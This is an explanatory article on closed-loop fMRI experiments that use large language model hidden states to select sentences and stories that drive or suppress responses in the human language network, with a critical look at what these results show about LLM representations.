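# What Closed-Loop Brain Experiments Show About the Internal Representations of Large Language Models

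## How language models are used to predict brain activity

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that processes and generates text. It learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting the next word or word piece. When a person reads, activity rises in certain parts of the brain, more for some sentences than for others. Since about 2019, neuroscientists have used the numbers an LLM computes while processing the same sentences to predict a good part of these differences.

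In most of this work, researchers record brain responses to a fixed set of texts and check how well an LLM accounts for them. In a closed-loop experiment, researchers also use the predictions to choose which texts people read or hear next, then check with new scans whether the brain responds as predicted. Two such experiments with language have succeeded, but it is less clear what they show about the models. The LLM may represent and use the features of those texts that drive the brain, or researchers may only be able to read those features out of the LLM's numbers.

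### Layers and hidden states

An LLM cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list in turn, mixing in information from the other tokens (in GPT-style models, only from the earlier ones). The list a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an embedding or an activation.

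GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 1,600 numbers, one per "unit". A sentence of six tokens therefore produces 460,800 numbers, and researchers have to choose among them. Most use the last token's hidden states, because in a left-to-right model only those can draw on the whole sentence. The alternative is to average over all the tokens. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried both methods and found that their predictions held up with either one.

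The choice of layer matters more. According to Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, lower layers typically emphasize words and grammar, while deeper ones capture broader meaning. GPT2-XL is now tiny and dated, but brain researchers still use it, partly because anyone can download it and look at its hidden states, and partly because it was the largest model of its kind available when some of the key experiments began in 2021.

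### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Active neurons use up oxygen, and the body responds by sending more fresh blood than they need, which changes the blood's magnetic properties enough for the scanner to detect. Zhang and colleagues put the delay at roughly four to eight seconds, so a reader reads a dozen or more words before the blood response to the first one peaks. The spatial detail is much better. Tuckute and colleagues recorded voxels (the smallest volumes a scan measures) two millimetres across, once every two seconds, though a voxel that size still contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

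Surgeons can place electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or inside it (depth electrodes). These record electrical activity without the delay, with millimetre precision in space and better than millisecond precision in time. Only patients have them, mostly people awaiting surgery for epilepsy, and the electrodes go where treatment requires, which leaves most of the brain uncovered.

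With fMRI, Tuckute and colleagues showed each six-word sentence for two seconds, waited four seconds, and estimated a single response to the whole sentence. With electrodes, researchers can measure the response to each word. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* averaged the signal over a 200-millisecond window and slid the window in 25-millisecond steps, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. It made a separate prediction for every step, electrode and layer of the LLM.

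### The language network

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language, whether people hear, read or sign it. Damage to these areas impairs language. The network's core has five areas, three frontal and two temporal.

Anatomy is a poor guide to the exact location of a person's language areas. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, marked the 20% of voxels that responded most to language in each of 706 native English speakers, then overlaid the maps. Even the most consistent voxel was in the top 20% in only about 78% of people. Averaging activity across people at fixed coordinates therefore mixes language areas in some people with neighbouring areas in others, some of which have quite different functions.

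Researchers use a short task called a localizer to find the language network in each person. The person reads ordinary sentences and, in separate blocks, strings of pronounceable nonwords ("las tuping cusarists fick prell"), one word or nonword at a time. Both involve looking at letters and working out how they sound, but only the sentences involve retrieving word meanings and combining them. Within five broad zones identified from earlier scans of 220 other people, the researchers keep the 10% of voxels that most clearly respond more to sentences than to nonwords.

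*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found that six versions of the localizer task picked out highly consistent areas within a given person. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut the time per word from 450 to 200 milliseconds and tested 24 people. The faster version worked better than the standard one, producing a stronger response to sentences and a weaker response to nonwords.

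Wolna and colleagues found 17 areas outside the five core language areas that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Most of these areas respond more strongly to language than to a demanding nonverbal memory task. But the language-selective areas outside the core fill less than 5% of the brain's gray matter, so a model that predicts the language network well predicts activity in only a small, specialized part of the brain.

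### The encoding model

An encoding model connects the LLM's numbers to the brain's. It is a regression, nearly always a linear one:

predicted response = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the hidden state for a sentence, n is the number of units (1,600 for GPT2-XL), and w is a list of weights, one per unit, which researchers fit to brain data. In practice they also fit a constant that sets the baseline. They leave the LLM unchanged. Each brain response needs its own w, so a study may fit a single w for the average response of the whole language network, or one for every voxel. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the voxel-by-voxel approach.

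Fitting 1,600 weights to 1,000 sentences runs into trouble at once. There are more unknowns than data points, so many different choices of w will typically reproduce the data perfectly, noise included, and most of them will do badly on a new sentence. Ridge regression deals with this by putting a price on large weights. It picks the w that minimizes

Σ (measured response − w · h)² + α (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

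where the sum runs over the training sentences and α sets the price. To choose α, researchers try many values and keep the one that best predicts sentences left out of the fit. Tuckute and colleagues tried 60 values and ended up with 10,000.

To see what the penalty does, suppose an LLM has only two hidden units. Brain responses are given in standard deviations above or below the response to an average sentence, so the constant can stay at zero. All the numbers are invented.

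| Sentence | Hidden state h | Measured response |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Tin prices forgave the quiet moon." | (2, 0) | 1.0 |
| B: "The children ran to the door." | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| C: "The court froze the singer's assets." | (1, 1) | 0.2 |

We fit the weights on A and B and test them on C. Without a penalty, w = (0.5, −0.6), which reproduces A and B exactly and predicts −0.1 for C. Ridge regression with α = 1 gives w = (0.4, −0.3). Its predictions for A and B are too close to zero, at 0.8 and −0.3, but its prediction for C is 0.1, which is closer to the measured 0.2. We chose these numbers to favour ridge, but with noisy data and hundreds of units, accepting a worse fit to the training data usually improves predictions on new data.

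The penalty reduced unit 1's weight by a fifth and unit 2's by half, because unit 1 took larger values in the training sentences. Ridge regression shrinks weights less for features of the hidden states that vary more, so the fitted weights depend on that variation as well as on what the brain and the LLM have in common.

Predicting responses to stories takes extra steps because new words keep arriving while the blood response lags behind. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) entered each hidden state four times, at delays of two, four, six and eight seconds, and let the regression weight each delay separately. It fitted the regression on eight scanning runs and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until every run had served as the test. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduced a software library for building encoding models, found on three story-listening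 datasets that both choices, the delay window and how the data are split, substantially changed the reported accuracy.

### Scores, ceilings and surprisal

The usual score is Pearson's correlation, r, between the predicted and measured responses to the held-out text. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. This score is called brain alignment, but it measures prediction accuracy and doesn't show that the brain and the LLM work alike. Halving every prediction would not change r, so a high r shows that the predictions have the right relative pattern, but not necessarily the right sizes.

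The more layers an LLM has, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance, so the best layer's score may be partly luck. To guard against this, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports the average r over all twelve layers of the model under test, a measure fixed in advance.

No model can reach r = 1, because the measurements contain noise unrelated to the text. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible given this noise and differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it by showing the same stimulus repeatedly and measuring how well the responses agree. Tuckute and colleagues showed each person each sentence only once, to keep people attentive, so they estimated the ceiling from agreement between people. It was r = 0.56 for the left-hemisphere language network. Squaring this gives the share of variance that reflects the sentences, about 31%.

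Against that ceiling, a model that scored r = 0.40 would have reached 71% of the attainable correlation, or 51% of the explainable variance. Both figures would be correct, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. The ceiling also depends heavily on the brain area. Tuckute and colleagues estimated it at only 0.07 in the left half of the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of mental effort. A poor score there hardly counts against an LLM, because there is so little reliable signal to predict.

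One other quantity comes up constantly. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given what came before it:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the word in its context)

If an LLM gives "door" a probability of 0.02 after "The children ran to the", the surprisal of "door" is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. For a whole sentence, Tuckute and colleagues averaged the surprisal of its tokens. Surprisal is a single number computed from the LLM's output, whereas a hidden state contains 1,600 numbers. Earlier brain-imaging studies had linked higher surprisal to stronger responses, so it is the obvious simple alternative predictor. Before crediting an LLM's internal states with a successful prediction, researchers need to know how well surprisal predicts the responses by itself.

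### Closing the loop

The method described so far is open-loop. Researchers choose the texts in advance, record the responses, and hold back some of the data for testing. The held-out sentences aren't used to fit the regression, but they usually come from the same sources as the training sentences and share their patterns. If long words and odd grammar tend to occur together in those sources, an encoding model can rely on the wrong feature and still predict the held-out responses well.

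In a closed-loop experiment, researchers use a fitted encoding model's predictions to choose the next stimuli, then test those predictions against new brain recordings. They can search for texts that have very high or very low predicted responses and are well outside anything in the training data. A model that relies on the wrong cue is much more likely to fail on these texts.

The idea came from vision research. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a neural network model of the visual system to make images that pushed neurons in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their natural levels of activity. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, also drove monkey neurons with computer-made images, but they selected which images to develop further based on the neurons' firing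 rather than a fitted model's predictions. Tuckute and colleagues then applied the model-guided approach to human language.

### Three questions

If people read the texts selected by the encoding model in such an experiment and their language network responds as predicted, that does not by itself show that the LLM and the brain represent the same property of the text. That conclusion combines three questions, which can have different answers even for a simple property, such as how easy a sentence is to picture.

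Researchers can test which properties of a text affect brain responses by varying one property, holding the others constant, and scanning people's brains. For example, they could test whether sentences that are easy to picture produce weaker responses. The LLM helps find candidate sentences, but any other method that found the same sentences would work as well.

To represent how easy a sentence is to picture, an LLM must have a feature in its hidden states that rises and falls with that property across all sorts of sentences. A regression with 1,600 inputs can predict the property without such a feature, by adding up small contributions from concrete nouns, short words and familiar phrases.

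A hidden state can carry information that doesn't affect the LLM's next word. The weights w come from the researchers' regression, and the LLM itself never computes w · h. To find out whether the LLM relies on that combination of units to produce its output, researchers have to change the hidden states along w and see whether the LLM's next-word probabilities change.

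## Sentences chosen by GPT-2 to raise or lower activity in the language network

Tuckute and colleagues ran the first closed-loop experiment on human language, scanning 14 people between October 2021 and December 2022. They tested whether an encoding model built on GPT2-XL could find sentences that raise or lower activity in the language network, including in people whose data were not used to build the model.

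### Choosing 500 sentences out of 1.8 million

Five people each read the same 1,000 six-word sentences. Longer strings of connected words produce stronger responses in the language areas, so if length had varied, the regression could have relied on it to predict the responses. Just over half of the sentences came from amateur adventure, fantasy and mystery fiction, which the researchers searched for sentences on about 180 topics. They drew the rest at random from newspapers, web pages, film dialogue, contracts and other sources. They removed sentences with typos or grammatical errors from this "baseline" set.

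For each sentence, the researchers averaged each person's response over the roughly 600 voxels of the left-hemisphere language network, then averaged over the five people to get one number. They needed the second average because one person's data would have been mostly noise. The median correlation between two people's responses to the same sentences was only 0.095.

The ridge regression predicted this number from the hidden state of the sentence's last token. Layer 22 of GPT2-XL worked best, with r = 0.38 on held-out sentences against a noise ceiling of 0.56. That is 68% of the attainable correlation, or 46% of the explainable variance (in one place in the supplement, the researchers describe the 68% as a share of variance). They chose the layer using these same scores, so 0.38 is probably slightly too high. Their later scans of new people don't have that problem.

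Next, Tuckute and colleagues ran the encoding model on about 1.8 million six-word sentences, nearly half of them from a crawl of the web. From each batch of up to 5,000 sentences, they kept the ten with the highest predicted activity and the ten with the lowest, then dropped the less extreme half of each list. They read the remaining sentences and removed 838 of the 1,841 high-scoring ones, for reasons such as being offensive or entirely in a foreign language, but none of the low-scoring ones. They then randomly chose 250 high-scoring sentences to "drive" the language network and 250 low-scoring sentences to "suppress" it, so the two sets are samples from the extremes rather than the 250 highest and 250 lowest predictions.

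Many of the drive sentences look like scraps of text from web pages, such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular." and "People on Insta Be Like, 'Gross!'" Another, "Turin loves me not, nor will," sounds more literary. The suppress sentences are mostly plain narrative, such as "We were sitting on the couch." and "Inside was a tiny silver sculpture." A typical baseline sentence is "A king must have an heir."

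None of the 500 selected sentences shared a run of five words with any baseline sentence, and only 39 shared a run of three. The drive sentences were still the harder test, because they included the kind of broken English that the researchers had kept out of the baseline set. The suppress sentences resembled ordinary text that the regression had already covered, and six of the suppress candidates were in the baseline set.

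### The response in new readers

Three new people each read all 1,500 sentences in random order over three sessions. On average, the response to the drive sentences was 85.7% higher than the response to the baseline sentences, and the response to the suppress sentences was 97.5% lower.

The scanner measures each response relative to looking at a cross on the screen, so a drop of 97.5% means that reading "We were sitting on the couch." barely raised activity in the language network above that level. The percentages are changes relative to the baseline response, so a small baseline response makes them large. In the statistical model of single responses, sentence type and presentation order together accounted for only about 6% of the variation. The effect of sentence type was highly reliable across hundreds of sentences, but no one could have identified it from a single trial.

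Tuckute and colleagues repeated the test on four more people with a more traditional design, in which five sentences of the same type appeared in quick succession. Responses were 12.9% above baseline for the drive sentences and 56.6% below it for the suppress sentences. Both effects went in the predicted direction, but the drive effect was less than a sixth of its earlier size. Part of the drop may be because five sentences in a row should produce a larger baseline response, which makes the percentages smaller. These participants may also have paid less attention, since they scored 62% on a memory test afterwards, compared with 70% for people in the slower design. Guessing would give 50%.

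The slower design also let the researchers compare predicted and measured responses sentence by sentence. The correlation between the predictions and the three new readers' average response was 0.43 over all 1,500 sentences and 0.30 over the 1,000 baseline sentences. The first figure is higher partly because the selected sentences widen the range of predictions.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how high these correlations could have been. They assumed every prediction was exactly right, added random noise as large as the disagreement between readers, averaged over three simulated people, and correlated the result with the predictions. This gave 0.62 for all the sentences and 0.39 for the baseline ones, so the encoding model reached 69% and 77% of the attainable correlation, respectively.

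The simulation may be a little generous to the model. It treats the predictions as the true signal, and ridge regression pulls predictions toward the average. If real responses to different sentences differ by more than the predictions do, a perfect model could beat 0.62. The Tuckute and colleagues supplement contains a formula that gives a second estimate:

ceiling = √(s / (s + 1/n))

Here n is the number of people in the average, and s is the variance due to the sentences divided by the variance due to noise, for one person. A ceiling of 0.56 with five people implies that s is about 0.09. If the new readers were as consistent as the first five, the ceiling for three people would be about 0.46, and the model's 0.30 on baseline sentences would be 65% of it, not 77%. That is still a good result, since the model was not fitted to the new readers' data.

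### Sentences edited word by word

The researchers also tried altering sentences to produce a target response. They started with a random sentence, ranked its words by their influence on the predicted response, and used an algorithm to replace up to four of them (up to five when trying to suppress the response). For each replacement, the algorithm assigned a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT2-XL's vocabulary. It then adjusted those probabilities to move the predicted response toward the target, using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change alters the prediction fastest.

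The method was not constrained to produce sensible English, and most of its output was not sensible. For example, it changed "It is not going to work." to "ARK is Kat going to IND.", which raised the predicted response from −0.10 to 0.71.

Two people read the edited sentences. Those meant to raise the network's activity produced a response 57% above baseline. Those meant to lower it also produced a response above baseline, by 19.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

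Tuckute and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the many edited strings that read like lists of unconnected words, a kind of text missing from the training data. For the suppress sentences, another, simpler explanation is that the algorithm never found strings with very low predictions. For example, it changed "She answered on the first ring." to "She stretched on the first ledge.", which lowered the prediction only to −0.24. The cutoff for the edited suppress sentences was −0.06, compared with −0.34 for those found by searching. We would therefore expect little suppression even if the encoding model were perfect.

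The cutoff for edited drive sentences was 0.57, against 0.50 for the found ones, so the encoding model predicted that the edited sentences would work better, but they worked less well. With two readers in one group and three in the other, this could be chance. But the edited sentences seem to be the problem, not the readers. The two who read them responded to the baseline sentences about as predictably as anyone else (r = 0.32), while the correlation over the full set, including the edited sentences, was only 0.22 out of an attainable 0.57.

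### What the driving sentences have in common

Tuckute and colleagues measured 11 properties of all 2,000 sentences in the study, including the edited ones, to find out why a sentence drives the language network. The encoding model's 1,600 weights don't explain this. They used GPT2-XL to compute each sentence's log probability, which is surprisal with the sign reversed. The other ten properties came from online surveys of 3,600 people, of whom 2,741 passed the quality checks. About 15 people rated each sentence on each of these ten.

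The table gives the correlation between each property and the language network's response, averaged over the people who read the sentence in the scanner.

| Property | 1,000 baseline sentences | All 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Grammaticality | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Plausibility | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Easy to picture (imageability) | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Likely to come across it | −0.41 | −0.38 |
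| Likely in conversation | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| About physical objects | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| About places | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Positive in tone | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| About people's mental states | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Exciting | −0.03 | −0.13 |

(For grammaticality and plausibility, the article's main text prints the figures from the right-hand column, although it presents them alongside baseline results.)

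The language network responds less to sentences that are more probable, grammatical, plausible, familiar and easy to picture. Surprisal explains only part of this. In the baseline set, imageability and familiarity each improved the statistical fit considerably after the researchers accounted for surprisal, while plausibility and grammaticality each improved it less. Whether a sentence was exciting or concerned other people's thoughts did not improve the fit.

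These properties are correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them affects activity in the language network. A sentence like "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." is improbable, ungrammatical, implausible and impossible to picture. Ratings of imageability and of physical content correlated at 0.75, and the researchers suspect that imageability explains the apparent effect of objects and places.

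Tuckute and colleagues report that near-gibberish strings, such as "LG'll obj you back suggested Git.", produced quite low responses. They describe an inverted U, with the strongest responses to sentences in the middle of the range for grammaticality and plausibility. The study's senior author, Evelina Fedorenko, says in MIT's *Complex unfamiliar sentences make brains language network work harder* that "the input has to be language-like enough to engage the system".

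The data support the downward half of that curve much better than the upward half. The most grammatical sentences produced clearly weaker responses than all the others. The least grammatical group did not differ significantly from the next group up, and differed only marginally (p = 0.037) from the two groups in the middle. The evidence for plausibility is somewhat better. Many of the sentences at the low end are probably the edited strings, which only two people read in the scanner. The upward half is still believable, because many earlier studies found weaker responses to word lists than to sentences.

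A follow-up study makes the general picture more convincing. In *A Two Dimensional Space Linguistic Representations Shared*, Tuckute (2025) scanned eight people in a more powerful scanner as they listened to 200 varied sentences. The analysis, which did not start from an LLM, found two patterns of response shared across individuals. One tracked how hard a sentence was to process, and the other tracked how abstract its meaning was. Together they accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance in individual brain responses.

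### Whether the experiment needed GPT-2's hidden states

If surprising sentences drive the language network, researchers might have been able to find them using surprisal alone, without the hidden states. At a reviewer's request, Tuckute and colleagues made this comparison by fitting new encoding models that each received only one number per sentence. They tested these models on held-out baseline sentences, as they had the original model.

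| Input to the regression | r on held-out sentences |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL hidden states, layer 22 | 0.38 |
| BERT-large hidden states, best layer | 0.37 |
| Surprisal from a 5-gram model | 0.23 |
| Surprisal from GPT2-XL | 0.22 |
| Surprisal from a probabilistic grammar | 0.15 |

The hidden states explained about three times as much variance in the brain responses as GPT2-XL's surprisal did, so they contain relevant information that surprisal leaves out. Surprisal from a 5-gram model predicted the responses as well as GPT2-XL's surprisal did, even though the 5-gram model is much worse at predicting text. A 5-gram model estimates each word's probability from the four words before it, in this case using counts from Wikipedia articles.

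This comparison only tests prediction. The surprisal models also predicted responses less accurately than the hidden states on the 1,500 sentences that the new readers saw, but the researchers acknowledge in the supplement that this test favours the hidden states, which were used to help select the sentences. A fair test would be a second closed-loop experiment, with 250 drive and 250 suppress sentences chosen by surprisal alone. Until someone runs it, we don't know how much of the 85.7% and 97.5% effects required the hidden states.

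An even cruder rule, choosing sentences by their source, might have produced part of the effect. The drive sentences came overwhelmingly from the web, and a large share of the suppress sentences came from fiction. Scanning people as they read random, uncorrected web fragments would show how much the encoding model's choices added.

BERT-large, another LLM of that era, scored nearly the same as GPT2-XL despite its different design. It has 1,024 units per layer instead of 1,600, and it learned by filling in blanked-out words, so its hidden states, unlike GPT2-XL's, draw on the words to either side. The near-identical scores could mean that LLMs with different designs converge on a feature that the brain shares. They could equally mean that the relevant property is easy to recover from almost any rich description of the text.

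The human ratings give some support to the second reading. Answers to a single question, how likely you are to encounter the sentence, had a correlation of −0.41 with the average response of ten people. This isn't directly comparable with the hidden states' 0.38, because averaging over ten people removes more noise than averaging over five. By the formula above, the ceiling for ten people would be about 0.69, so the survey question reaches 59% of the attainable correlation, somewhat less than the hidden states' 68%.

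Tuckute and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that LLMs and the human language system "appear to arrive at a similar representational space", though they allow that the underlying hardware differs. This seems to go beyond what the experiment can support, because a representational space has many dimensions and the encoding model predicted a single number for each sentence. Two systems can both encode how odd a sentence is and how hard it is to picture, yet differ in nearly everything else they encode.

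The edited sentences come closest to directly testing whether GPT2-XL and the brain share the feature that the regression picked out. If they do, strings that raise the feature in GPT2-XL should also raise the brain's response. This held for sentences that people had written, but much less well for strings built specifically to raise the predicted response. We would expect that result if the regression relied on several cues that normally occur together and the algorithm had separated them. GPT2-XL and the brain may still share a feature that the linear regression captured only roughly. The researchers also never changed GPT2-XL's hidden states to see how this affected its output, so the study does not show whether GPT2-XL uses this combination of units for anything.

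### Few readers, short sentences and one average

The main result comes from only three people, the replication from four, and the data on edited sentences from two. Each person in the main test read 1,500 sentences, so the individual estimates are fairly reliable, and the language network is similar enough across people for the predictions to apply to new people. But all 14 participants were native English speakers aged 21 to 31, and the sample is too small to estimate well how much the effect varies from person to person.

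The sentences were also short and shown without context. "They went up the stairs together" is easy to follow alone on a screen, but it would be very surprising in the middle of a legal contract. People normally read sentences in sequence, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same properties would matter as much in connected text.

Finally, the encoding model predicted the average response of the whole language network. In the first five readers' data, the responses of the five areas correlated with each other at between 0.70 and 0.83, which gave the researchers grounds for averaging them. But averaging hides the remaining differences between areas. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that surprisal alone predicts the frontal areas relatively well, while predictions for the temporal areas improve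 when the regression also includes features from inside an LLM. To drive a single voxel or a small area, researchers would need an encoding model fitted to that target.

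## Stories written to test what single brain areas respond to

The second closed-loop experiment targeted much smaller brain areas, often a single voxel. Tuckute and colleagues had predicted how strongly the whole language network would respond to a sentence. Researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University and two campuses of the University of California instead tried to describe in a few words what a voxel responds to, such as "food preparation". They then had an LLM write stories to test that description in the scanner, a method they call generative causal testing. They posted their first preprint in 2024, and Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026) announced that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper.

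### From 20 hours of stories to two words

Three people each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. For every voxel, the researchers fitted one encoding model on the hidden states of LLaMA and another on those of OPT, both LLMs from Meta. Averaged over the cortex, the LLaMA-based models had modest accuracy on new stories, with r = 0.08, 0.15 and 0.17 in the first, second and third participants. A model given only the word rate scored about 0.03. The models predicted some voxels much better than the average, and the researchers worked with those.

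The researchers used the encoding models to score short word sequences from the stories and kept the 50 that most raised a voxel's predicted response. They gave GPT-4 a random 30 of these, asked what they had in common, and collected five candidate explanations.

To choose among the candidate explanations, the researchers had an LLM write ten phrases that fit each one and ten that did not, then ran all the phrases through the encoding model. A good explanation produces a large gap between the model's predictions for the two sets of phrases. For one voxel in the second participant, this process selected "food preparation".

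The check filters out bad summaries with little effort, but it only compares the explanation with the encoding model. If the regression has learned the wrong pattern, "food preparation" could describe the regression perfectly but the voxel badly. Only new brain recordings can show whether this has happened.

For the new recordings, GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph had a different assigned topic. The instructions asked for a paragraph about food preparation that included several related words, with examples, and then for a next paragraph that continued the story but dealt with something else. Every paragraph was therefore the test for one voxel and part of the baseline for the others:

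driving score = mean response during the voxel's own paragraph − mean response during the other paragraphs

Scores are in standard deviations of the voxel's signal. A positive score for the food voxel means it responded more to cooking than to the other topics in the same stories, such as birthdays, directions and injuries.

The participants read these stories, although the encoding models were built from brain responses to spoken stories. This made the test harder but more convincing, because a voxel that tracked some feature of the narrators' voices would have failed it. The researchers later played five of the stories to the second participant as synthetic speech, and the effect was slightly smaller but still significant.

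### Predicted and measured responses

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraphs written for them than to the rest. About half would do so by chance. The average driving score was 0.198 standard deviations.

That is a small effect. If the signal follows a bell curve, a voxel's signal would be higher in a single scan during its own paragraph than in one during another paragraph about 56% of the time. The food voxel's score was higher, at 0.60, which corresponds to about 66%.

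The second participant read six stories, more than anyone else, so that person's estimates are the most informative. In the table, reliability is how closely the voxel's responses agreed when the same ordinary story was repeated.

| Explanation | Predicted score | Measured score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Communication | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
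| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Emotional expression | 1.94 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Moments | 1.84 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Injury or trauma | 1.62 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Directions | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Negativity | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Laughter | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Rejection | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Death | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
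| Emotion | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 | 0.17 |

The encoding models correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 14 of the 17 voxels, but their predictions of its size were badly wrong for nearly all of them. The average measured score, 0.26, is less than a fifth of the average prediction, 1.49. The predictions were more useful for ranking the voxels. Predicted and measured scores correlate at 0.67, or about 0.49 without the "measurements" voxel.

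One reason for the inflated predictions is that a paragraph written about measurements mentions far more of them than any passage in the training stories. A linear model adds up the contributions of all these mentions, and some of its predictions for single moments exceeded ten standard deviations, which real fMRI signals never approach. The edited sentences in Tuckute and colleagues' experiment also took an encoding model outside its training data, but those were mostly nonsense, whereas here the predictions were too high even though GPT-4's stories are fluent.

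The researchers estimated the highest possible scores by capping extreme predictions and scaling the rest according to each voxel's noise. With a cap of three standard deviations, the measured scores averaged 37% of the estimated maximum, and other reasonable caps gave between 32% and 49%. These percentages are rough. The estimate for the food voxel relies on a noise-corrected correlation of 1.17, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1, and the "birthdays" voxel scored 0.26, above its estimated maximum of 0.21.

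The researchers also examined why the stories failed to drive some voxels. The stories matched their explanations, and a closer match did not bring a higher driving score. The encoding models also predicted a rise in response to the paragraphs that failed. The most likely cause is therefore the encoding models, which may have relied on the wrong cues.

The scanner records the whole brain, so each paragraph also produced a map of every area that responded to its topic. The food paragraphs raised activity in a visual area at the bottom of the brain, close to one that responds to faces. Other groups had recently found that this area responds to pictures of food, and here it responded to written descriptions. This supports "food preparation" as an explanation, since the pictures and sentences have little in common apart from their subject.

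### When two language models agree

The stability score was the best guide to whether a voxel would respond as predicted. It measures how well the LLaMA-based and OPT-based encoding models agree about that voxel. To calculate it, the researchers rank the same word sequences by predicted response under each model and correlate the two rankings.

Suppose the LLaMA-based model ranks five phrases: "chop the onions", "a hot oven", "the kitchen table", "my older brother", "ten miles north". If the OPT-based model swaps the first phrase with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the rank correlation is 0.8. If it instead ranks the oven first, then the brother, the miles, the onions and the table, the correlation is −0.1. In the second case, both encoding models might still predict the voxel's responses to ordinary stories equally well, but GPT-4 would produce different explanations from their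 rankings.

In all three participants, voxels with higher stability scores had higher driving scores. One possible explanation is that LLaMA and OPT share features with each other and with the brain, and that the voxels driven by those features are the ones that respond as predicted, but the correlation could also have less interesting causes.

Both encoding models learn from the same brain recordings, so their regressions will tend to find the same signal in a voxel where it is strong. If the voxel is mostly noise, each regression fits that noise using its own LLM's hidden states, and the rankings diverge. Noisy voxels are also harder to drive, so stability could predict success simply because it picks out voxels with good data.

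The table above gives some evidence against this. Across the 17 voxels, the correlation between reliability and measured score is only about 0.07, and the food voxel was among the least reliable but had the second-highest score. However, the researchers measured reliability with one ordinary story, and a voxel that responds to cooking will look unreliable if the story hardly mentions it. A better test would check whether stability still predicts the driving score among voxels that respond equally consistently to the topics they respond to most.

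LLaMA and OPT are also similar models. The same company developed both, trained both to predict the next token, and used overlapping training data. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about LLMs in general.

Finally, as with GPT2-XL and BERT-large, the two may agree because the property is easy to recover from almost any description of a text. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* used an LLM to answer 606 yes/no questions about every ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories, then fitted encoding models that used only the answers. A model with just 35 of the questions reached an average correlation of 0.097 on new data, nearly 14% higher than an older model based on which words tend to occur together. Even that older model partly reproduces the food result. In the second participant, the brain map of its weights for the word "cook" correlated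 at 0.43 with the map of responses to the food paragraphs.

A high stability score is a good reason to trust an explanation of a voxel, because it shows that the explanation does not depend on the quirks of one LLM. It also shows that a linear regression can extract similar information from both LLMs, but the rankings cannot show whether the LLMs store that information in the same way.

### Place areas, prefrontal patches and the language network

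The researchers also applied the method to eight brain regions with better-known functions, averaging over the voxels in each. Many of the explanations were unsurprising. For three regions that respond to places, GPT-4 summarized the preferred phrases as "travel and location names", "scenes and settings" and "direction and location descriptions". Paragraphs written for any one of these regions raised activity in all three.

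To separate the three regions, the researchers looked for explanations of how each differed from the other two. In the third participant, each region responded selectively to the paragraphs written for it. In the second, only two did. The retrosplenial cortex responded to location names such as Tokyo, and the parahippocampal place area to unappetizing foods, but text about spatial positions and directions, written for the occipital place area, raised activity in all three. The first preprint and the revised manuscript agree on these results, so Microsoft Research's statement that the method "teased the three apart" is true of only one participant.

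The explanation "unappetizing foods" makes more sense as a description of text that raises this place area's activity without raising its neighbours' than as something a place area would generally respond to. It need not describe the area's main function, and the same person's parahippocampal place area also responded to scenes. The instructions for these paragraphs also told GPT-4 not to name specific locations, which would have helped keep activity in the retrosplenial cortex low.

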